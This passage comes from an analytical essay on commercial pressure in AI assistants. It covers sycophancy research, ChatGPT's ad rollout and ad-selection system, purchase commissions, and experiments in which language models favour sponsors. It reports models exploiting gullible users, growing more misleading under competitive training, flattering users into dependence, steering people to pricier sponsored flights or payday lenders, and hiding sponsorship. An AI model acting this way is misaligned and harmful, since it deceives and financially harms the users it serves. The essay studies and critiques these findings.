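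The experiment's obvious weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. They also wrote the susceptible users' profiles to suggest that those users were gullible, though the result held up without that hint. The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to find and exploit a small group of users, but not that this has happened in any commercial assistant.

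*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when models compete for an audience. Two open models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. The table shows a variant in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another model then checked new messages against the original facts.

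| Task | Model | Pairings won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stick to the facts. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

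The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger and more consistent than it is. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and the "increase in sales" is a margin in head-to-head comparisons, not extra sales. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no more often, so the deception in that case looks more like a side effect than a means of winning.

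One part of the result carries over to people. When human participants compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate predicted from the simulated audience.

### Whether flattery brings people back

Sycophancy was common before the April update, in other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster 51% of the time on Reddit forum posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong.

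In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who got the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced afterwards that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. According to the 2025 preprint of the study, they also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

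The critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people disliking harsh criticism rather than enjoying flattery. People's stated intentions after one chat are also only a rough guide to what they will do a month later.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) partly addressed both problems. It compared a sycophantic GPT-4o with two other versions, a neutral one that presented several perspectives and one that challenged the user. About 1,360 Americans took part for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, while a control group had none. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends or family.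 They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

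Participants in the three-week study were paid to come back, so it can't show whether flattery makes people more likely to return by choice. The best evidence for that is still the unpublished A/B test of HH. But the study does raise a problem for OpenAI's plan, announced after the April update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Google's long ad experiments worked because people gradually learned which ads to ignore. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant, however, didn't seem to tire of it. They felt more understood as the weeks went on, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. Users turned against HH within two days, so crude flattery can drive people away. But if the flattery is milder, measuring satisfaction for longer might just make it look better.

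### Whether subscriptions solve the problem

A common answer to worries about advertising is that people should pay for their assistants. A company that relies on subscriptions has to offer something worth paying for, which OpenAI describes as its long-term focus. Charging a flat monthly fee also gives a company a reason not to keep people talking for hours, since every answer adds to its computing bill.

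The argument is strongest for assistants used for work, because a programmer can check whether the code runs, and a company that buys assistants for its staff can compare them and switch. It is weaker for advice and companionship, where users mostly judge the product by how it makes them feel.

A subscription business needs people not to cancel. If 5% of subscribers leave each month, the average one stays for 20 months and, at $20 a month, pays $400. If the company cuts that rate to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. The company earns the extra $100 whether people stay because the answers improved or because leaving would feel like losing a friend.

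GPT-4o shows that the second reason exists. One user wrote to Altman that GPT-5 had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". OpenAI brought 4o back only for paying users, so some users had to subscribe to use a model they were attached to. When the company later prepared to retire it, some users begged Altman to keep it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says it took the demand for 4o's warmth into account in later models and let users adjust how warm ChatGPT is.

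Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was an earlier warning. It ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. When it began charging for erotic messages, the paywall revealed users' dependence but did not reduce it. Distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

None of this proves OpenAI set out to exploit attachment. Adults may reasonably want a warm chatbot, and withdrawing one that people rely on can hurt them too. OpenAI also made GPT-5 less flattering, which made it somewhat less popular. But the HH episode happened at a company whose consumer income came from subscriptions, so subscriptions don't prevent this kind of drift.

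Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer owes loyalty to users who come to rely on its assistant, much as a trustee owes loyalty to beneficiaries, because the developer controls how the assistant behaves and users can't check what it is optimizing for. On this view, a developer has a conflict of interest as soon as engagement, retention or satisfaction metrics shape the assistant, even if no user comes to harm, so the source of the money may matter less than it seems. Legal scholars disagree about whether such duties fit digital services. Including satisfaction also makes the standard very demanding, since almost every developer trains on it in some form.

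Subscriptions do avoid one conflict that advertising creates. A flattering assistant may keep a subscriber paying, but the company earns nothing extra when that subscriber picks one airline over another.

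## 2025 and 2026: advertising enters AI assistants

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it, and every answer they get costs OpenAI money. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" for the company and said he found the combination of ads and AI unsettling. *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Workshop Digital, attributes his change of mind more to pressure from growing competition and rising computing costs than to ideology.

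### The five principles

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads, and published five principles for them. It began the test in the United States on February 9. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the principles as follows:

- Mission alignment: ads help to pay for free and cheap access.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, which OpenAI optimizes for "what's most helpful to you".
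- Conversation privacy: advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see chats.
- Choice and control: users can dismiss ads, delete their ad data and turn off personalization.
- Long-term value: ads help people discover products they will like.

In January, OpenAI explained the last principle by saying that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The February post leaves that sentence out. The omission doesn't withdraw the promise, but that promise was the only commitment that limited what OpenAI could optimize the whole product for, rather than how it handled ads.

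The test covered logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. People on the free plan could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI ruled out showing ads to anyone it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

In *Our approach to advertising*, a Hacker News thread about the January announcement, one commenter compared OpenAI's promise of separate, labelled ads with Google's announcement of AdWords in October 2000. Google had described its ads as "clearly separate from the search results". Google still labels its ads, but the label is now much less noticeable, so a company can keep such a promise and still make its ads less distinct.

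### From a US test to 89 countries

On March 26, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed ads. It didn't say what the metrics were or how small a change they could detect. In Google's experiments, users took months to change how they responded to ads, so six weeks was early to look for an effect. A low dismissal rate is hard to interpret because people who ignore ads have no reason to dismiss them. The users who mind ads most can pay to avoid them or switch them off, so OpenAI would have missed these users if it measured trust only among people who still saw ads.

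The Next Web (2026) reported on April 1 that ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at an annualized rate of $100 million. In May, OpenAI gave advertisers a self-service tool called Ads Manager and the option to pay per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the annualized rate had reached $1 billion by the end of August and that the company's measures of trust had "remained strong". This claim about trust was vaguer than the one in March, and it too came without figures.

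Even so, OpenAI was well behind its own plan. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives its goals as $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Suppose, generously, that OpenAI had earned at the August rate on every one of the 203 days since the test began:

$1 billion × 203/365 ≈ $0.56 billion

To reach $2.5 billion, it would have had to earn the other $1.94 billion in the last 122 days of the year. That is an annualized rate of about $5.8 billion, nearly six times the August rate.

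The 2030 goal of $100 billion is even more demanding. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue is less than a dollar per user. If 1.2 billion people used it in 2030, $100 billion would be about $83 per user. OpenAI could reach that by attracting more users, charging advertisers more, showing ads to more of its users or showing each of them more ads. AdExchanger pointed out in June that Meta took 17 years to reach $100 billion in annual ad revenue.

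A missed revenue forecast led Google's ads team to declare its Code Yellow in 2019. Nothing published shows a similar emergency at OpenAI, but the company has clearly been in a hurry. In *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*, The Information reported in October that the ads business, which had at times seemed like an afterthought, was releasing a flurry of products.

OpenAI also let other companies sell its ad space. On September 10 Amazon began offering ChatGPT ads to some of its own US advertisers, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment*. In early November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported deals with two companies whose software places ads across the web. OpenAI's own system still controls which ads run in both arrangements. Judging by the second report's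 title, OpenAI had more ad space than its advertisers were buying. Google found that it could do better in the long run by leaving a space empty than by showing a weak ad, but a company short of its revenue target will find that hard to do.

On October 21, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, up from 63 in September, but 63 plus 26 is 89, so OpenAI's total is probably right. OpenAI also says that more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns since the launch, including any who have since stopped. The Information describes them all as current users of the platform and compares them with 20,000 in late August, which may exaggerate the growth.

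### New formats, and how the pace compares with search

ChatGPT's first ads were labelled cards below the answer, which *ChatGPT Shows Ads* (2026) compared to old web banners. OpenAI had more ambitious plans from the start. In January Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, wrote that people might soon see an ad and "directly ask the questions you need to make a purchase decision". *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes this as a sign of where ads are heading, and doubts that advertisers will be content with a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in its personal conversations. By early summer OpenAI was hiring engineers for image, video, conversational and interactive ads, according to Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format*.

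On September 16, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots sponsored by a business that users can talk to after clicking on an ad. OpenAI's promise of independence covers ChatGPT's answers, and nobody would expect a company's sales agent to be neutral. The risk is that users won't keep the two apart. They may ask ChatGPT which mattress to buy, click on an ad, and go on chatting in much the same way with an agent that works for one mattress company. Clicking on a search ad takes people to a different website, which usually looks different too.

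On October 5, OpenAI introduced ads with large pictures, which it planned to try first while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), these ads are labeled and kept separate from the image the user asked for. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, points out that the format uses the processing time between prompts. Someone waiting for an image has little else to look at, whereas a card below an answer competes with the answer for attention. The format also lets OpenAI earn money from waiting time, while search companies have had good reason to make their pages faster. On October 26, OpenAI gave advertisers access to a format with several images per ad, according to its *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

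Google moved more slowly than OpenAI. It started AdWords in 2000, began charging per click in 2002, and kept a column of text ads beside the results until 2016. OpenAI added per-click pricing after three months and had announced three new formats by the end of the ninth month. Part of the difference is that Google and Overture had to work out how to sell ads on searches. OpenAI can copy methods the industry has used for two decades and hire people who know them, so its speed isn't evidence of bad faith.

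Rapid changes to advertising make slow harm harder to detect. OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents, visual ads and multi-image ads within six weeks. If trust in ChatGPT fell over the winter, OpenAI would struggle to tell which of them was responsible unless it had withheld each one from a separate group of users. So far, though, ChatGPT's ads have kept their labels, and OpenAI hasn't made the labels fainter as Google did.

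### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

On October 21, OpenAI published a post called *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, listed on its *Engineering* page. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the system in some detail. A user might, for example, ask for help planning a first camping trip with two small children.

The ad system first converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts about similar things get similar numbers. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), advertisers describe the conversations they want in up to 280 characters of ordinary language, for example "parents planning outdoor trips with young children". These descriptions replace the keywords that advertisers bid on in search.

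In the next step, retrieval, the system looks for ads whose embeddings are close to that of the conversation. It uses an approximate index, which finds most of the close matches quickly without comparing the conversation with every ad. For the camping trip, it might return ads for tents, campsites, sleeping bags and car rental.

A language model that OpenAI trained to pick candidate ads then reads the chat, and it can use information that a simple match would miss. If the parents mentioned three messages ago that they already own a tent, the model can leave tents out, while a search engine working from the words "family camping tips" wouldn't have that information.

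The nominated ads go through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, spread each advertiser's budget over time and remove duplicates.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model as coordinating the whole process, including the auction, but the auction tool, not the model, determines the price and placement. OpenAI's help page on ad basics calls it a relevance-weighted second-price auction, the same family as Google's, and suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. If the auction ranks ads by bid multiplied by relevance score, an ad with a $3 bid beats one with a $5 bid when its relevance score is more than 5/3 times the other's.

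Finally, the system can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, ChatGPT shows the ad below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT selects ads since the launch. In a February post, it said that when several advertisers qualified, it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. The auction now also counts bids, so a less relevant ad can win if its advertiser bids more. This is a small, openly documented case of objective drift, and it happened within months. The change isn't alarming in itself, because it affects only the choice of ad and ad businesses usually take bids. But the February post no longer accurately describes how ChatGPT picks ads.

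Since October, OpenAI has also been able to rewrite advertisers' headlines, resize their images, translate their text and change which page an ad leads to, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). The aim is to make ads more relevant. If OpenAI uses clicks to tune these edits, its models will learn to write ads that people click, whatever the advertiser first wrote.

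### What is separate from the answer

When it launched the test, OpenAI already said in its help pages that ads ran on systems separate from the chat model, TechInformed reported. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads business, described the separation as visual and technical in an interview summarized in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. In the more exact October description, the ad services, their models and their code are all separate from the system that writes the answer, so an outage on the ad side doesn't delay a reply.

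This is a meaningful safeguard. If ChatGPT can finish its answer while the ad system is down, the answer can't depend on which ad won the auction for that message. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, in which the model is told who the sponsor is and favors it. Researchers have found that many models favor a sponsor named in their instructions.

The separation between answers and ads runs in only one direction, because the ad system has to read the conversation to choose ads. An answer that mentions products gives it more to match than one that suggests borrowing a tent from a neighbour, so answers can affect revenue even if the model that writes them knows nothing about ads. The separation also applies only while ChatGPT is answering. It doesn't limit which figures OpenAI looks at when it trains the next model or decides which candidate to release. For those decisions, users have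 only OpenAI's promise that it optimizes answers for helpfulness.

### Which claims outsiders can check

| OpenAI's claim | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Ads have labels and sit outside the answer | Look at the screen |
| Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads | Use test accounts |
| No ads appear near sensitive topics | Hold many test conversations and count |
| Ads are relevant | Collect ads and have people judge them |
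| Advertisers don't see chats | Buy an ad and inspect the data that comes back |
| Ads don't influence answers | Compare answers, though small or gradual effects are hard to detect |
| Ads and answers use separate models and code | Very little without access to OpenAI's systems |
| Users trust ChatGPT as much as before | Run independent surveys, since OpenAI's metrics are private |

Outside data doesn't always match OpenAI's description of its ads. OpenAI said in March that relevance was improving. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported on data in which the ads got a reasonable number of clicks but had disappointing results after the click. Both may be true, but clicks are a poor proxy for relevance because people also click ads on irrelevant topics.

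OpenAI's rule against ads near sensitive topics, including health, is harder to check than it looks, because OpenAI decides what counts as sensitive. One of the success stories in its October announcement is WeightWatchers, which paid 15.3% less for each new customer on ChatGPT than its average in paid search. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the rule, since the ads could have appeared next to recipes, but many people who ask for low-calorie recipes are thinking about their health.

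Privacy is a similar grey area, because advertisers can't read chats but can still infer something about users who click their ads. If a company aims an ad at people who have just lost their jobs, it can guess that anyone who clicks the ad is one of them. OpenAI says it has safeguards against such narrow targeting.

In April, AI Beat (2026) pointed out that OpenAI controlled every step from displaying an ad to counting the purchase on the merchant's site, so no one else could see the whole path. Large platforms have a motive to overstate how well their own ads work. OpenAI has since opened up measurement considerably, and more than a dozen outside firms now help with it. Some are exploring experiments that compare regions with and without the ads. Other firms are piloting checks on whether ads appear beside conversations that would embarrass the brand.

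All of these outside checks are for advertisers. A handbag company can find out from an independent firm whether its ChatGPT ads brought in new customers, but users have no comparable service to find out whether ads have changed ChatGPT's advice on handbags. The methods would be similar, since experiments that withhold ads from some regions could also compare the answers people get there with those people get elsewhere.

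### What other companies decided

Google put ads in AI-written answers before OpenAI did. It began showing them in AI Overviews, the answers at the top of its results page, in 2024, and started testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search, in 2025. Google and Microsoft, which has ads in its Copilot assistant, fill these ad slots from advertisers' existing search campaigns, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. Neither company had to build an advertising business from nothing. Google's AI answers appear on most of its searches, so ads beside them may already reach more people than ads in ChatGPT.

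In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved so early. Google can afford to wait because it earns money from search ads, while OpenAI has no comparable business to support it. But Google could also decide to put ads in Gemini if people start asking it the shopping questions they now type into search.

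Meta earns ad revenue from its assistant without putting ads in it. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose which ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries, leaving out sensitive subjects such as religion and health. Ad labels can't help users here, because the conversations contain no ads. Meta gains knowledge of its users from the assistant, so it profits when they reveal more about what they want.

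Elon Musk's xAI has made the least cautious proposal. In August 2025 Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its Grok chatbot, and said the money would help pay for expensive chips. He argued that when a user is trying to solve a problem, an ad for the solution would be ideal. The argument has some merit, as it does in search. But putting the paid suggestion inside the answer gives up the separation between paid and unpaid content that OpenAI promises and that search engines have kept, even as their ad labels have become less noticeable.

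In late 2024, Perplexity, an AI search company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions, which users could click to continue a search. It later phased them out, and its executives explained in early 2026 that ads could make users doubt the answers. This is weak evidence about how users react, because the ads never earned much and Perplexity lost little revenue by dropping them. OpenAI's experience suggests that ads don't reduce users' trust, at least if its private trust metrics are sound.

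Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside the conversation and product placement in answers. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to get people to use Claude more often and for longer, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It advertised the decision during the Super Bowl with parodies of chatbots that slip ads into personal advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the parodies dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out that kind of ad. He said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to serve the many people who can't pay.

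Altman has a point about access. Search reached billions of people because ads paid for it, and a good free assistant is worth a great deal to someone who can't afford $20 a month. Anthropic also gives up less revenue by forgoing ads, since most of its income comes from businesses and developers, and it left open the option of changing its policy, provided it explained why. But its argument about incentives doesn't depend on its motives. The flattering ChatGPT update of 2025 showed that OpenAI already had reasons to want people back every day, and ads give it another.

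### Commissions on purchases

A company can also earn money from purchases made through its assistant. In March 2025 Altman suggested a fee of about 2% on purchases made through ChatGPT's research tool, and said OpenAI would never take money to change its recommendations. That September OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let US users buy from some merchants without leaving the chat. The merchant paid OpenAI a fee on each sale.

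OpenAI said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI justified this by saying it was convenient for users, and a quick checkout is. However, only merchants with Instant Checkout paid OpenAI, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the ranking favored convenience or fees. In March 2026 OpenAI moved away from the feature and let merchants use their own checkouts, which removed much of the problem for the time being.

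The fee on purchases is likely to return as agents do more of people's shopping. A uniform fee is better than letting merchants compete to offer the highest one, because it gives the company no reason to prefer one participating merchant over another at the same price. The company still has a reason to prefer more expensive products, since a 2% fee earns it $8 on a $400 flight and $15 on a $750 flight. It earns nothing if it recommends a merchant outside the scheme or advises the user to take the train or stay at home.

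Commissions may be worse for users than ads in one respect. A person who sees an ad for a hotel can ignore it and pick another. If an agent books the hotel, the user may never see the alternatives, and there is no sponsored card to label. The company still has a reason to avoid overpriced bookings, because a traveller who learns that the same room was cheaper elsewhere may not use the agent again. It has much less reason to avoid poor choices of hotel, which are harder for users to detect afterwards than high prices.

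### Senator Markey's letters

In January 2026, soon after OpenAI's announcement, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI about advertising in chatbots. He worried that people who confide in a chatbot may not recognize when it is selling them something, and that children are especially easy to mislead. He also asked what companies would do with sensitive conversations. An assistant might show no ads while someone describes an illness and still use that conversation to pick an ad a week later.

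In its February text, OpenAI rules out ads near health and other sensitive topics but says that past chats can influence which ads a user sees. It doesn't say whether past chats about health are an exception. Users can turn off this use of their chats, but they would first have to know why they might want to.

Markey has also introduced a bill on the subject. In the meantime, the FTC can apply its general ban on deceptive advertising to chatbots, as it did to search engines in 2002. The case for disclosure is at least as strong for an assistant's answers, because a single written recommendation looks more like advice than a list of links does. But the FTC never brought a case over the labels on search ads, even though anyone with a browser could see them. It is much harder for a regulator to establish whether an assistant recommends a hotel because the hotel is good or because it pays a commission.

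## 2024 to 2026: experiments on models under commercial pressure

Researchers can find out by experiment whether a commission affects what an assistant recommends, because they decide who pays and can run the same conversation hundreds of times. Several teams have run such experiments on language models since 2024. Some put the commercial pressure in the model's instructions, as the company running the assistant would. Others put it in the web pages that the assistant reads, which outsiders can influence without the company's help.

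### Seven ways to favor a sponsor

Wu and colleagues, who built the flight-booking assistant that featured commission-paying airlines, ran the broadest of these tests. They derived seven situations in which a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's from the FTC's rules against deceptive advertising and the philosopher Paul Grice's description of cooperative conversation as truthful, relevant, clear and the right length.

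| Situation | What would favor the sponsor | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, and the sponsored one costs about twice as much | Recommending the sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book an airline that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsored alternative | Every model did so at times, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
| The model describes both flights | Lying or using flattering language | No lies detected; Claude Opus 4.5 flattered the sponsor in 0–4% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast in 93–97% |
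| The model mentions a sponsored flight | Not saying that it is sponsored | 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leaving out the price | 21% of the time on average |
| A student asks for help with a math problem that the model can solve | Sending the student to a paid study service | Every model solved the problem, but many also promoted a service, up to 74% of the time |
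| A user in financial trouble asks for advice | Recommending a payday lender, which makes short, very expensive loans | Nine of ten models did so at least 60% of the time |

In the flight tests, the researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so any bias a model had toward a particular airline would average out. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning mode and type of user. A rate based on 100 trials can be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

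The models differed widely. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The larger Claude and Gemini models treated users much better than the smaller ones did, but the larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated users worse than their smaller versions.

A model can also protect users in one situation and fail them in another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it didn't disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 never pushed a study service on a student, but it suggested the payday lender in 71% of cases. The instructions in both of those tests asked the model to promote the sponsor only when necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that recommended the lender was not only obeying but also misjudging what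 would help someone short of money.

### Richer users and dearer flights

The models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6%. They inferred the user's situation from details such as occupation. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate for well-off users rose by about 17 points on average. The rate for poorer users fell by about 9 points, but that drop could be due to chance.

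To separate concern for the user from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and what commission the sponsor paid. They then fitted this formula to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ordinary flight costs *c*ₙ, the sponsored flight costs *c*ₛ, the user's wealth is *w*, and the commission rate is *r*. *α* represents the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, *β* its sensitivity to the user's costs, and *γ* its sensitivity to the company's income.

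If the sponsored flight costs $1,300 and the alternative costs $600, the extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but only 0.35% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. A model with a high *β* therefore recommends the sponsored flight far more often to the second person. Most models did respond to the user's wealth. Their response to the commission was weaker and less consistent, although models that nearly always chose the sponsor had little room to choose it more. For the most part, then, the models favoured the sponsor because the prompt suggested it, not because they were calculating how to earn the company more money, and they did so somewhat less when the extra cost was large relative to the user's wealth.

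When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. When the user could afford neither, the models recommended the sponsored flight 31% of the time, even though it would have left the user deeper in debt.

The researchers also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time, and nobody has explained why. A company that wants its assistant to put users first therefore has to check that its instruction has the intended effect.

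### What held up when others repeated the tests

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average (range 17% to 81%). All ten recommended it more often to well-off users.

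The user's wealth again affected the rate more than the commission did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

The results on payday lenders were even worse than the original ones. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 of their trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The counts come from a search for keywords, including general phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also be counted as promoting them. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

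They also report that their estimate of *α* for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. This may be a coincidence, because the original values appear to be probabilities (they all lie between 0 and 1), whereas 0.81 is a log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%.

Getting this far was harder than Maier and colleagues expected. They worked from the description in the original paper and ran into three errors, each of which shifted a rate by tens of percentage points:

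- A second AI model judged each reply, but a limit on its output was so low that it spent its whole allowance on reasoning and returned no verdict. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of roughly 65%.
- Some models delivered their answer in a different data field from the usual one. The software stored an empty reply, which made those models seem to bring up sponsors less often than they did.
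- The judge could read the model's private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared, and concluded that the model had told the user. Hidden sponsorship came out at 3%, where the original paper had about 96%.

Even without errors, the choice of judge affects the results. For the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three models judged them. The rate of hidden sponsorship was 5%, 33% or 34%. The finding that many models favor sponsors still holds, but the exact rates are unreliable, especially for concealment. Anyone who compares rates from two studies, or from the same model a year apart, has to use the same judge.

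Maier and colleagues then tested a defense users could apply themselves. They added a sentence to the user's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models.

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the sentence also includes a rule for choosing. Another version, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight but no table, reduced the rate on the open models to 2.4%. Nobody tested the table alone. The advice still works for flights, where "cheapest acceptable" is a sensible rule. It is less useful to someone who wants a good therapist or a reliable used car and doesn't know what rule to give.

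For GPT-4o, an instruction from the company to serve only the customer lowered the rate from 45% to 26%, while a sentence from the user lowered it to zero. But users have to know to add that sentence, and someone desperate for money may not think to ask a chatbot for a comparison. Maier and colleagues also did not test whether asking for one would help with payday loans.

### Susceptibility and drift

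*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the results show only that models follow instructions, which is good for safety. It argues that the tests were not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini were steering their users. It also objects that the researchers treat the cheapest flight as the best one.

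The complaint about price has limited force, because the two flights had comparable schedules and the researchers picked the sponsors at random. The main objection is correct, because in all of these tests the model was told who the sponsor was, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's separate ad system doesn't do that. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, cite the only audit of real chatbot ads they know of. That audit, by Lurie and colleagues, also found that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from the model's text.

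The experiments measure susceptibility, which is how a model behaves if its operator names a sponsor. None of them followed a real product over time, so they can't show objective drift. They also didn't change the models themselves. Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their rates don't show what would happen if a company trained a model on revenue. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

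Susceptibility still matters because most of the tested models would readily favor sponsors if OpenAI or a competitor stopped keeping sponsors out of the prompt. The setup is also closer to the assistants run by travel sites and online shops than to ChatGPT. These companies recommend what they sell and may earn more from some sales than from others, so adding a sentence to the prompt that favors certain suppliers would be an ordinary business decision for them.

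### Whether people notice ads inside answers

If a company put ads into its answers, users might object or leave, as they did when search engines sold their top results too openly, but they would first have to notice the ads. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that wove product recommendations into its replies and gave it to 179 people who thought they were assessing its personality. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers with ads, and some got ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

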